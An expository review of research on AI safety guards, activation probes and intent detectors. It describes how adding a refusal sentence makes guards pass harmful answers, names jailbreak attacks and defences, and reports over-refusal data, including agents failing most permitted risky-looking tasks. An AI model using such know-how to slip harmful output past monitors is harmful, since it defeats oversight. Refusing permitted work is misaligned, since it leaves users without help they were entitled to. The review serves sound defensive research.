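Guards that judge a model's answer also rely on a shortcut, treating refusals as safe, although checking the answer instead of the user's request looked like a way round the problem of unstated goals. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) audited the 21,286 answers to harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, the data used to train WildGuard. Of these, 10,651 were refusals, all labelled "unharmful". In GR-Train, the data used to train a guard called GuardReasoner, 114 of 19,750 refusals (0.58%) were labelled "harmful".

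The imbalance comes from how developers make such data. They tend to collect harmless answers from models with safety training, which refuse, and harmful answers from models without it, which don't. But an answer can contain a polite refusal and still give the harmful information.

Feng and colleagues tested whether guards had learned the association by adding a refusal sentence to harmful answers and changing nothing else. The table shows the share of 282 harmful answers for which at least one of three such sentences changed the verdict from harmful to harmless. For comparison, it also shows the share for three sentences that contained no refusal.

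| | Refusal added | Other sentence added |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner, 1 billion parameters | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner, 8 billion parameters | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard had flagged only 67% of the unaltered answers, so the refusals undid more than half of its correct detections. The sentence's meaning mattered as well as its words. A fragment without the refusal changed no verdicts, a bare "I cannot" changed 5%, and complete refusals changed between 20% and 38%.

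Both Nemotron guards were trained on Aegis2, which includes 5,200 safe answers added to make the data more varied, some of which explain a danger or suggest an alternative. This fits the idea that the training data caused the shortcut, though the guards also differ in other ways. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, whose training data is not public, also showed the effect, generally more strongly in their smaller versions.

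WildGuard also gives a separate label for whether an answer is a refusal. When an added sentence changed its harm label, the refusal label also changed in only 62% of cases. For the larger Qwen3Guard, the figure was 19%. So mistaking harmful answers for refusals doesn't explain all of the changes.

Feng and colleagues partly removed the shortcut by switching off the components of each guard most involved in it, between 0.7% and 8.6% of the total. Across seven guards, the average rate of changed verdicts fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, while performance on unaltered answers hardly changed. This addresses one known cue, and an operator would have to discover the others before addressing them.

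### Test sets with the same cues

A detector's published score often fails to expose its shortcuts because the test prompts contain the cues it relies on. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) examined AdvBench and HarmBench, two of the most widely used safety test sets. Their most frequent phrases included "step-by-step instructions", "steal sensitive information" and "without getting caught". People who want to hide a harmful goal seldom use such phrases, so a detector can do well on these sets by recognising language that it would rarely encounter in use.

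Many of the prompts are also near copies of each other. Golchin and Wetter scored the similarity of every pair, with 1 meaning identical text. Over 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts had a near copy at a threshold of 0.95, and over 11% had one at 0.99. At 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench was unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Mathematics problems contain more incidental detail than one-line commands, which may explain some of the gap. HarmBench had much less duplication, with 16% of its prompts duplicated at 0.85, compared with 3.5% of the mathematics sample used for comparison.

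Duplicate prompts distort a detector's score because one success counts many times. In a test of 100 prompts, for example, 80 might be variants of a single request and the other 20 all different. A detector that recognises the common request and half of the others would score 90%, but it would have recognised only 11 of the 21 distinct requests, or 52%.

Near-duplicate prompts also weaken the separation between training and testing. Researchers commonly train a probe on a random 80% of a set and test it on the rest. If a test prompt has one near copy in the set, there is an 80% chance that the probe was trained on that copy, so it can classify the test prompt correctly by memorizing the copy. High recall on such a test therefore doesn't show whether the probe recognizes harm, matches a list of phrases or has memorized near copies of the test prompts.

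### Probes as word counters

Activation probes might seem less exposed to this because they don't read the text. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested the idea on seven open models. They trained each probe on one set of harmful prompts and on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and then tried it on sets it had never met. These are the accuracies for the largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion parameters:

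| | Harmful examples from BeaverTails | Harmful examples from ForbiddenQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts from the training sets | 100% | 99.4% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 79.2% | 89.8% |
| HarmBench (harmful) | 16.5% | 0.0% |
| AdvBench (harmful) | 21.7% | 1.2% |

The probe in the right-hand column was nearly perfect on material like its training data but flagged nothing in HarmBench. A plausible reason is that it learned to treat questions as harmful, because ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions while Alpaca, like AdvBench, consists largely of commands. This is the reverse of the rule in WildGuard's training data.

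A further experiment supports this. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the test prompts with innocent content while keeping their grammar and length. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the results. When GPT-4o then rephrased these innocent prompts without changing their meaning, the probes tested on the new versions flagged at most 17%.

Classifiers that only counted words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100% on familiar data, almost as well as the probes. This alone is weak evidence of what the probes respond to, since two methods can reach the same answers in different ways. The rewriting experiment is better evidence. However, all of this evidence comes from probes trained on one harmful and one harmless set, and a company would normally train on more varied material.

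### When a score falls below chance

*The Illusion of Intent*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that the AUROC of probes separating harmful from harmless prompts fell from a perfect 1.0 to below 0.10 once the most predictive words were removed.

The measure used earlier, the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, is called AUROC. Suppose two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.6, and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give about 0.5.

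If a probe had depended only on certain words, removing them should have reduced its performance to chance, about 0.5. A value below 0.10 means that it ranked the harmless prompt higher in more than nine pairs out of ten, so reversing its rankings would give an excellent detector. Its scores must therefore still have contained some information about the label, but in the wrong direction.

This could happen if the probe had been balancing two cues. Suppose it adds 3 points for each alarming word and subtracts 1 point for every ten words of length, because long harmless texts sometimes contain an alarming word by chance. A harmful prompt with two alarming words and a length of 20 words scores 6 − 2 = 4, and a harmless one with 10 words scores −1. If the alarming words are removed but the length is kept at 20 words, the harmful prompt scores −2 and the harmless one still scores −1. If every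 pair were like this, the AUROC would go from 1 to 0. The method of removing words could also have introduced artifacts into the harmful prompts. Either way, the drop is strong evidence that the original score depended on vocabulary, but it doesn't measure how well the probe detected intent.

In *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how far each new message moved a model's activations along a direction associated with harm, then added up the movements over an agent's whole run. In one analysis of two Qwen3 models, the direction picked out single harmful messages quite well, with AUROCs of about 0.8, but for whole runs the AUROCs were 0.41 and 0.48, slightly worse than chance. The researchers traced this to ordinary messages, which had negative scores on average (−6 in one model and −28 in the other).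 The total therefore sank as the run went on and usually peaked at the first message, before anything harmful had arrived.

The researchers removed the components of the direction that varied most among harmless messages, and the AUROCs rose to 0.86 and 0.89. Those components mostly reflected how late a message came and whether it was from the user or a tool. The corrected direction may still respond to inserted instructions rather than to harm, because the harmful runs in this test were copies of harmless ones with instructions inserted. Testing it on runs with harmless instructions inserted in the same way would help to distinguish these possibilities.

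### Training on contrasting pairs

*The Illusion of Intent* proposes a remedy called contrastive intent probing. The training data consists of pairs of prompts that share vocabulary, one with harmful intent and one without. Under the imaginary ban, one prompt might be about removing red wine from a tablecloth and the other about removing a tablecloth from under red wine.

The reasoning is easiest to see for a simple probe that scores activations h by multiplying them by weights w. What separates the two members of a pair is

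w · (h of the harmful prompt − h of the harmless prompt)

Whatever the two prompts in a pair have in common cancels out, including most of what their shared words contribute. To widen the gap between the prompts, training has to find weights that respond to something else, such as how the roles are arranged. In a pilot study, the method did substantially better than ordinary probes on pairs with the same vocabulary, but a pilot can't establish how well it works on unpaired prompts.

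These pairs come close to the missing test described earlier, in which the words stay the same and the relations change. Sharing vocabulary is a looser requirement, because two prompts can contain the same nouns but differ in a verb that gives away the harmful one. A related test suggests that ordinary probes perform poorly even on loosely matched prompts. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) cites work by Schwarz in which AUROC fell to between 0.59 and 0.69 on harmful and harmless prompts about the same topic.

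### Harm or the decision to refuse

Mishra and colleagues also ran the broadest comparison so far between activations and plain text. They trained several classifiers on the same 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts, some using the activations of 15 models and some using only the text. They then tested the classifiers on 2,248 prompts, reworded so that harmful ones looked innocent and harmless ones looked suspicious.

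| | Reads | AUROC on reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | Activations | 0.65 |
| Weighted word counts | Text | 0.75 |
| Sentence embeddings with a linear classifier | Text | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | Activations | 0.81 |
| Llama Guard 3 (not trained on these prompts) | Text | 0.81 |

All of these methods scored at least 0.96 on familiar prompts. Their scores diverged on reworded prompts, where Latent Guard did worse than a program that counts words. The linear probe did about as well as the sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text produced by a much smaller model. The probe was clearly better only on persuasively worded harmful prompts, where its AUROC was 0.11 higher. Activations therefore seem to contain useful information that the embeddings lack, but a probe needs many examples to detect it.

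This makes the most favourable results for probes harder to interpret. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports a direction for harmful intent in 12 models, with an average AUROC of 0.98 and a recall of 80% at a false positive rate of 1%. But word counts alone reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on the familiar prompts in the other study, so a high AUROC can't show that a probe is tracking intent unless the test also controls for vocabulary.

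The activations in the table come from the last token of the user's request. Activations taken just before the model starts its reply give a stronger signal. With its threshold set to give as many false alarms as the models' own refusals, Latent Guard caught 44% of the reworded harmful prompts at this later point, while the models refused 32%.

That gain might come from detecting harm, or from detecting that the model is about to refuse. To find out, Mishra and colleagues took pairs of models, A and B, and looked only at prompts that one refused and the other answered. Let π(A) be the AUROC with which A's score predicts A's own refusals on these prompts, and π(B) the same for B. They calculated

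Π = π(A) + π(B) − 1

Models A and B always disagree on these prompts, so whenever one refuses, the other complies. If both scores reflected the same judgement of the prompt, they would rank the prompts alike. The better they predicted A's refusals, the worse they would predict B's, and Π would be 0. Π was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply, so the later signal depends much more on whether the particular model will refuse.

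A detector that reads this decision adds little beyond the model's own refusals. Much of its apparent gain came from the study's method of counting refusals, which was to search for stock phrases. Of 135 replies to harmful prompts that this method counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others refused in different words or gave a partial or sanitised reply.

### Harmless requests with alarming words

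The same shortcuts that let harmful requests through also stop harmless ones. On the safe half of XSTest, which includes a question about killing a Python process, the probes of Wang, Wei and colleagues wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the prompts. *OR-Bench* (2024), by Cui and colleagues, has more than 80,000 prompts for testing over-refusal, including a hard subset of harmless ones. Tasawong and colleagues ran six guards on both sets, and we can calculate from their precision and recall figures how many of XSTest's 250 safe prompts each guard flagged. The table shows five of the guards.

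| | Harmful XSTest prompts caught | Safe XSTest prompts flagged | False alarms per correct alarm, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 91.5% | 1% | 1.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 77.0% | 3% | 0.4 |
| NemoGuard | 92.5% | 15% | 1.2 |
| ShieldGemma | 86.5% | 20% | 0.9 |
| Aegis-Defensive | 89.0% | 30% | 1.6 |

WildGuard has by far the best combination of results on XSTest but almost the highest false-alarm rate on OR-Bench. This may be because XSTest's safe prompts contain nearly as many "safe" words as the safe prompts in WildGuard's training data, while OR-Bench mixes questions with commands. A guard can apparently pass a test for over-reliance on one kind of word by relying on another kind. An operator who checked only XSTest would have expected very few complaints from users.

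Specialist vocabulary raises the same difficulty, because a probe meant to detect dangerous biology could easily end up responding to any biology. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) therefore includes a test set of harmless prompts that each contain several biological terms.

Adding harmless prompts with alarming words to a detector's training data makes it less likely to flag such prompts by mistake. Mishra and colleagues trained probes partly on over-refusal sets and tested them on 236 ordinary instructions altered so that a word or two sounded violent or criminal. With the threshold set on those instructions, the probes caught far more harmful prompts than the models refused. The improvement did not carry over to harmless prompts written with the elaborate framing that people use to get round safeguards. At the same threshold, the linear probe flagged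 59% of these, while the models refused only 4%.

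## Whether detectors can be trained to infer intent

Most guards learn from prompts labeled safe or harmful with no explanation, so they can rely on shortcuts such as question marks and alarming words. Contrastive probing and training on rewrites at several levels of explicitness are both meant to remove these shortcuts by changing the examples. Another option is to change the task, so that the detector has to write down what the user wants before it gives a verdict.

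### A dataset of written intentions

Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, tested whether detectors can be trained to infer intent, using a dataset called AIMS. To find difficult prompts, they trained three small classifiers on part of WildGuard's training data and ran them on the rest. They kept prompts whose average predicted chance of being harmful was between 35% and 65%. About 70% of the selected prompts are labelled adversarial in the WildGuard data, meaning they were written to get past safeguards.

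Six university students wrote one sentence about what each prompt's user wanted and rated its harmfulness on a four-point scale. Their instructions were to describe the goal and leave out the disguise. For example, for a prompt about a sharpshooter called Raven in a dystopian future, the student wrote that the user wanted tips on improving their aim in a video game. The final dataset has 1,724 annotations on 1,275 prompts.

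The students often disagreed about harm. After Ferrao and colleagues reduced the scale to safe or harmful, Cohen's kappa was 0.55 on the 225 prompts that more than one student had annotated. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If half of the labels were "harmful", two people labelling at random would agree 50% of the time, and a kappa of 0.55 would mean the students agreed about 78% of the time. Some disagreement is unavoidable on prompts selected for being borderline. But the other 1,050 prompts have only one annotation each, so the intent recorded as correct is usually one student's opinion.

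### Four ways to train on intentions

Ferrao and colleagues used the annotations in four kinds of training. One was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce the student's sentence followed by the label. They measured the results by F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R) and is high only if both are high. On two validation sets, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters reached an F1 of 0.750 after this training, compared with 0.668 when it learned only the labels. Both versions learned from the same prompts, so this is good evidence that the sentences help.

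In preference learning, the model learns to prefer the student's annotation to a wrong intent that the model generated. In one version, that intent had led the model to the wrong label. In the other, the model gave the right label but misdescribed the user's goal.

In distillation, a larger model sees the correct label and writes reasoning that leads to it, and a smaller model, the student, learns to imitate that reasoning. Ferrao and colleagues tried 12 pairs of models, with and without intents in the reasoning. Including an intent worked better for nine pairs, and for six of those the best intents were the student's own.

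The last method was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its reasoning, an intent and a label, and receives a reward:

reward = format × label × length × intent

The label factor is 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. The length factor is 1 if the stated intent is 0.5 to 1.5 times as long as the student's sentence, and 0.5 otherwise. For the intent factor, another language model compares the two sentences and gives 1 for a good match, 0.5 for a decent one and 0.1 for a bad one. A well-formatted answer of suitable length with the right label therefore earns 1 if it states the goal correctly and 0.1 if it gets the goal wrong.

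The table shows F1 scores for models trained on AIMS and for other guards. The average covers five public test sets, including the two shown.

| | Average F1 | XSTest | ToxicChat | Milliseconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.691 | 0.836 | 0.441 | 7 |
| ShieldGemma, 27 billion parameters | 0.709 | 0.823 | 0.703 | 53 |
| WildGuard | 0.804 | 0.945 | 0.652 | 6 |
| GuardReasoner, 8 billion parameters | 0.804 | 0.919 | 0.681 | 32 |
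| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120 billion parameters | 0.807 | 0.944 | 0.643 | 25 |
| Nemotron Safety, 4 billion parameters | 0.809 | 0.851 | 0.733 | 8 |
| AIMS, fine-tuning (Llama) | 0.792 | 0.908 | 0.664 | 5 |
| AIMS, preference learning (Llama) | 0.812 | 0.884 | 0.733 | 6 |
| AIMS, distillation (Gemma 3) | 0.822 | 0.936 | 0.702 | 33 |
| AIMS, reinforcement learning (Llama) | 0.836 | 0.958 | 0.743 | 25 |

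The best AIMS model also beat GPT-5.4, which scored 0.815 without special training. But the AIMS model trailed three of the guards on each of two other test sets, and ShieldGemma on the third. The comparison may favour AIMS slightly, because Ferrao and colleagues used other parts of ToxicChat and another test set to choose between versions of their models. Some guards had a similar advantage on their own developers' test sets.

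The preference-learning score comes from the best of ten runs, chosen on the validation sets. Over all ten runs, the two versions averaged 0.795 and 0.786, about the same as fine-tuning alone.

### What the reward for faithfulness adds

To measure the effect of the reward for intent, Ferrao and colleagues trained another model with only the format and label factors of the reward. This model also had to reason about the user's goal and write it down, but it got no reward for identifying the goal correctly. The comparison largely isolates the effect of checking the stated intent from that of asking for one, although the full reward also adds the length factor.

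The average F1 was 0.818 without the check (95% interval 0.807 to 0.830) and 0.836 with it (0.824 to 0.847). Most of the gain came from XSTest, where the score rose from 0.904 to 0.958, and ToxicChat, where it rose from 0.685 to 0.743. On WildGuard's own test set, which has many disguised prompts, the score fell slightly, from 0.871 to 0.863. The check may therefore help more with false alarms than with hidden goals.

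The errors that only reinforcement learning corrected were mostly false alarms. For the prompt "Impersonate a data scientist", the fine-tuned model and the one trained with the full reward both described the goal as impersonating a data scientist, but the fine-tuned model labelled it harmful and the other labelled it safe. A detector's verdict can therefore depend on something other than the intent, even when the detector states the intent correctly.

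The judge that compares the intents is unreliable. Ferrao and colleagues had a domain expert review 100 of its comparisons from the preference-learning data, including 50 in which the judge had rejected the intent. The expert agreed with the judge's decision in 74% of cases, and a second person agreed in 66%. The two people agreed with each other in 80%. Random mistakes would make training less efficient, but the model could learn any consistent bias the judge has.

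In a distillation experiment on the same prompts, about half of the improvement over ordinary training came from the students' new labels. The average F1 was 0.800 with WildGuard's original labels, 0.811 with the students' labels, and 0.822 with the students' labels and intents.

Ferrao and colleagues mention fiction, role-play, educational framing and long stories as disguises, but report no results for analogies, contrasts or sequences. Their dataset can't easily provide those results, because the students left the disguise out of their descriptions.

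### Asking for the aim before the answer

A model can also state the user's aim without extra training. In *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender* (2024; COLING 2025), Zhang, Ding and colleagues first had the model identify the essential intention of a request, with attention to safety, ethics and legality. They then had it answer the request, with instructions to take that intention into account and follow its safety policy.

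The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded, averaged over four or five kinds of attack. The third column gives the rate for the best of four other defences, which included reminding the model to be safe and asking it whether the request was harmful.

| | No defence | Best other defence | Intention analysis | Seconds per request, without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79.0% | 32.4% | 2.9% | 10 and 17 |
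| ChatGLM-6B | 72.5% | 11.6% | 2.9% | 14 and 19 |
| MPT-30B | 70.0% | 14.3% | 8.3% | 142 and 223 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 60.0% | 5.4% | 3.7% | 168 and 198 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 13.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 7 and 11 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 6 and 8 |

The method was tested on models that are now old. It helped most with those that had little protection of their own. For Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, a simpler defence worked almost as well.

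Inferring the intention may not be what makes the method work. Zhang and colleagues replaced the stated intentions with a placeholder or random tokens before the second step. The defence weakened as they replaced more of them, but even when they replaced all of them, fewer than 10% of the attacks succeeded. The two-step format and the safety instruction seem to provide much of the protection.

Identifying the intention wasn't always enough to prevent harmful answers either. MPT-30B identified nearly all the intentions in one set of disguised requests but still gave harmful answers to 19.3% of them, while Vicuna-7B gave harmful answers to 0.3%. This is direct evidence that a model may understand a harmful request and answer it anyway, a possibility raised by the earlier experiments on refusal.

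Combining the two steps into one saved time and worked about as well for Vicuna-13B, but ChatGLM-6B then gave harmful answers to 39% of the same set instead of 6%. The two-step version also made some models less helpful. Llama 3's win rate against a reference model's answers fell from 78.8% to 69.6%, although Vicuna-13B's rose slightly.

The attacks in this study used role-play, nested fiction, automatically generated text, other languages and ciphers. None of the named sets tests analogies, contrasts or sequences.

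In *Reactivating Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for intent in the request and the answer together. Their program, SENTINEL, pauses at intervals while the model is writing and finds the parts of the request closest in meaning to the answer so far. It scores these parts for harm and stops the answer if the score is too high. The threshold should let through about 97.5% of harmless prompts. Chen and colleagues report that attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time, even on Mistral-7B, a weakly protected model.

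SENTINEL is well suited to a request buried in distracting text, since removing the distraction leaves the request. The Merlot question would give it much less useful text, because it selects words from the request and the answer, and neither the question nor the answer "salt" mentions removing a stain. The tests covered requests mixed with harmless ones and requests split into fragments, but not analogies.

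### Reasoning about how a prompt is built

A detector can try to work out how a user hid a goal as well as what the goal is. Pu, Li and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Beyond Surface-Level Detection*, which appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026, and call their method Cognitive-Driven Defense. They described 13 known attacks as combinations of 21 basic operations, such as replacing words, translating text or placing one fictional scene inside another. They trained models to look over the whole prompt, identify suspicious operations, infer the hidden aim and decide whether to refuse.

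A second stage of training uses reinforcement learning. An answer earns one point for the right decision and one for consistent reasoning, plus a bonus if the model proposes an operation that isn't on the list. The bonus is larger when the model is less certain about the words it uses to name the operation. This bonus is meant to encourage the model to look for unfamiliar disguises.

These are the success rates of attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, measured on 100 harmful requests. Pu and colleagues classify the first three attacks as familiar and the last four as new. SafeDecoding, the strongest competing defense against most of the new attacks, changes how the model chooses each word.

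| | No defence | SafeDecoding | Cognitive-Driven Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 29.8% | 0% | 0% |
| ReNeLLM | 93.9% | 7.9% | 1.0% |
| CodeAttack | 78.7% | 5.1% | 1.0% |
| FunctionAttack | 88.3% | 11.2% | 2.5% |
| FlipAttack | 94.4% | 10.5% | 6.3% |
| SeqAR | 93.2% | 8.4% | 4.1% |
| QueryAttack | 91.1% | 9.2% | 3.9% |

After the first stage of training alone, the four new attacks still succeeded 13% to 33% of the time, so the second stage matters. However, FlipAttack may not be entirely new, since it is named for flipping text and reversing text is one of the 21 listed operations. An attack counted as successful only if the answer got the worst of five possible harmfulness scores, so a partly harmful answer counted as a successful defence.

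The method didn't make the models more likely to refuse harmless prompts. On OR-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate fell from 15.1% to 8.2%. Pu and colleagues report that generation took only 12% to 18% longer, but they measured the time per token, so the figure doesn't include the extra time users wait if the model writes a long analysis before answering.

None of the 21 operations is an analogy or a contrast. The closest are hiding a goal in a puzzle and giving the model examples in the prompt. The bonus might lead a model to discover analogy as a new operation, but nobody seems to have tested this. Even if it did, the detector would have to interpret the analogy correctly, since harmless requests use analogies too.

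### Comparing a request with a safe counterpart

*MirrorShield* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, avoids defining harm in advance. For each request, a language model writes several harmless "mirrors" with about the same length and grammar but a different meaning. A mirror of "He makes a cake" might be "She reads a book".

The system then compares how the protected model processes the request and two of its mirrors. For each token, it measures how widely the model spreads its attention over the other tokens. If aⱼ is the share of attention that goes to token j, the spread is

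H = −Σ aⱼ log aⱼ

which is zero if all the attention goes to one token and larger if it is spread out. The final score compares the difference between the two mirrors with the difference between the request and a mirror:

score = |H(mirror 1) − H(mirror 2)| / |H(request) − H(mirror 1)|

Suppose H is 2.0 for the first mirror and 2.3 for the second, a difference of 0.3. A request with an H of 2.3 also differs from the first mirror by 0.3, so it scores 0.3/0.3 = 1 and passes. A request with an H of 3.5 differs by 1.5, so it scores 0.3/1.5 = 0.2 and the system treats it as suspicious. The system then simplifies the request and asks follow-up questions until the score rises.

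The average success rate across ten kinds of attack fell from 73.4% to 3.6% for Vicuna and from 31.5% to 0.6% for Llama 2. SafeDecoding reduced these rates to 8.3% and 1.9%. The reported time per token rose by about 6%, and Llama 2's win rate on ordinary questions fell by one point.

Pu and colleagues report a detector that was 97% accurate on a set of 100 harmless prompts and 100 attacks at a threshold of 0.80, the best for this set. At 0.90, accuracy was only 75%, so an operator would have to set the threshold carefully and check it on other data.

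The score measures whether a model processes a request unusually for its length and grammar. That could reveal a convoluted attack, but the model might process a short analogy in ordinary words normally. The mirror of a harmful analogy could be a harmless analogy with the same grammar, and there is no obvious reason for attention to spread differently over the two. The tests can't show whether the score would detect harmful analogies, because none of the ten attacks is described as using analogies, contrasts or sequences.

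A comparison can also hold the task constant and change whether it is allowed. Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBoundary*, did this for agents, which are models that can take actions with software tools. Each of their 1,000 families contains four versions of a task that use the same tools and similar steps. An invented family might look like this:

| | Permitted | Not permitted |
|---|---|---|
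| **Looks routine** | Tidy a folder of the user's old drafts | Tidy a folder that turns out to belong to somebody else |
| **Looks risky** | Erase a whole database that is labelled as a disposable copy | Erase a colleague's database to cause trouble |

The two most important versions are the task that looks risky but is permitted and the task that looks routine but isn't. An agent that reacts to alarming words will fail both. Human reviewers found that the intended contrast between the two held in 98% of the families they checked.

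| | Risky-looking permitted tasks completed | Routine-looking forbidden tasks handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |

The two Qwen models are the most useful comparison. The uncensored one completed 90% of the permitted tasks, so most of the ordinary model's failures were probably due to caution rather than lack of skill. But the uncensored model also completed far more of the forbidden tasks. GPT-5.5 would look nearly perfect if judged only on the forbidden tasks, but it completed fewer than a third of the permitted ones.

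Yang and colleagues also trained a small module that revises an agent's reasoning just before each action, using what the agent has learned so far in the task. Across ten agents, completion of permitted tasks that looked risky rose by an average of 18.2 percentage points, and safety on forbidden tasks that looked routine rose by 5.4. Information learned partway through a task can therefore correct some of an agent's first impressions.

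The forbidden tasks in this test look routine, but they aren't conveyed by analogy, contrast or sequence. The same design would work for those forms, though. Each family could contain a harmful and a harmless request conveyed by analogy, and the same two requests stated openly. A detector that treated analogy itself as suspicious would flag both analogies, while one that relied on openly harmful wording would flag neither.

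### Harm that emerges during a reply

Harm may also become apparent only gradually, as when a sympathetic conversation turns into dangerous advice. *AERIC* (2026) describes an activation probe that tries to detect this while the model is still writing its reply. For each token, it combines three scores:

score = f − αc + βr

The first, f, estimates whether harmful text is about to begin. The second, c, measures signs of safe support, so that the probe doesn't react to every emotional conversation. The third, r, measures whether the reply is moving away from safe replies to the same kind of prompt. The numbers α and β weight the last two.

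The probe smooths the result by adding 30% of the new score to 70% of the previous smoothed score, so one unusual token has a limited effect, but several in a row can raise an alarm. The scoring parts have only 387 trainable parameters in total.

The table shows AUROC on two sets of replies in which the harm is often implicit. The probe read the activations of two different models.

| | DiaSafety (dialogue) | Harmful Advice |
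|---|---|---|
| AERIC with Qwen3-8B | 0.714 | 0.858 |
| AERIC with Gemma 4 | 0.718 | 0.829 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 0.683 | 0.822 |
| WildGuard | 0.686 | 0.678 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.490 | 0.371 |

AERIC did better than the guards, though its 95% intervals overlap with those of Qwen3Guard-Stream on both sets. An AUROC of about 0.71 means it would rate a random harmless reply as more harmful than a random harmful one about 29% of the time. Its clearest advantage is speed, since it made replies take only 2.3% longer on average, compared with 79% for Qwen3Guard-Stream.

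The probe flagged the reply within its first 64 tokens for 64% of openly harmful HarmBench requests to Qwen3-8B and 47% of those to Gemma 4. The researchers had set its threshold to flag at most 10% of safe replies in separate data.

AERIC was trained mostly on explicit harm, so its results on implicit harm are encouraging. But it detects harm in the model's reply, not the user's goal, and it monitors a single reply as it is generated instead of inferring a goal from many messages. The study doesn't test analogies, contrasts or sequences. A harmful request conveyed by analogy might still produce a detailed reply that the probe could recognise as harmful, but a one-word reply would give it little to analyse.

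### What a relational detector would look like

All of these detectors leave the relations in a request implicit. An explicitly relational detector would write them down and compare them with the relations in a list of forbidden requests. Under the imaginary ban on stain removal, the forbidden request would be REMOVE(anything, red wine, tablecloth). For the Merlot question, the detector would have to produce:

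REMOVE(sponge, chalk, blackboard)

REMOVE(?, Merlot, white linen)

The first line is the base and the second is the candidate inference about the target. The detector would also need the facts that Merlot is a red wine and that white linen can be a tablecloth. It could then match the second line with the ban. It should allow the tablecloth trick, whose relation is REMOVE(person, tablecloth, red wine), because the wine and the tablecloth have swapped roles.

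SME could do the matching, but somebody would first have to turn the sentences into relations. *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-Derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model for this step. Its system, YARN, splits a story into events and describes each one in more general terms. In one story, Johnny has too many projects, works hard and gets a raise. YARN describes the projects as a "tasks workload" and a "struggle", and the raise as a "work reward" and a "gain".

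YARN then looks for the best one-to-one match between the events of two stories. It takes two events from each story, a₁ and a₂ from the first and b₁ and b₂ from the second, and scores how well they correspond:

score = ½ [similarity(a₁, b₁) + similarity(a₂, b₂)]

YARN measures how similar phrases are by comparing numerical summaries of them. It starts with the highest-scoring match, adds others that don't conflict with it, and sums their scores. Unlike SME, it doesn't require identical relations, so it can match "struggle" with "difficulty". But this raises the problem of how similar two relations have to be, which Gentner wanted to avoid.

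Khojasteh and colleagues asked YARN to choose the story most analogous to a given one. One test used very short stories with four choices, and the other used longer stories with two. In the longer ones, the right answer was either about a similar subject or about a different one. These are the results with Qwen3-8B:

| | Short stories | Longer, similar subject | Longer, different subject |
|---|---|---|---|
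| Guessing | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B alone, immediate answer | 37% | 52% | 52% |
| Qwen3-8B alone, after reasoning | 41% | 79% | 42% |
| Matching events as written | 17% | 67% | 24% |
| Matching general descriptions | 41% | 67% | 46% |
| The same, plus labels such as "struggle" or "gain" | 46% | 63% | 47% |

Abstraction clearly helped. Without it, the matching program tended to pick stories with similar wording and did much worse than chance when the right answer was about a different subject. With it, the program did slightly better than the model alone on the short stories, but still did worse than chance on longer stories about different subjects.

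In the hardest cases, the right story was about a different subject and the wrong one was about the same subject. A filter would face this problem with the Merlot question and the tablecloth trick. The best version of event matching got 41% right with Qwen3-8B and 42% with Llama 3.1, below the 50% expected from guessing. Qwen3-8B beat chance in every category when YARN reduced each story to a single phrase, but that left only one item on each side and no structure to align.

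Some of the mistakes would be serious in a filter. The similarity measure rated "reward for hard work" and "rejection after hard work" as very similar because both contain "hard work". A filter with this flaw could confuse removing a stain with causing one. The language model also sometimes changed who did something, for example by replacing a neighbour who had just graduated with a worker.

Both models were small, and a stronger one would probably write better descriptions. But in these tests one of the stories was always right, so YARN only had to pick the best match. Most requests to a chatbot match nothing on a list of forbidden requests, so before YARN or a similar system could screen them, its developers would have to show that it can tell when nothing matches.

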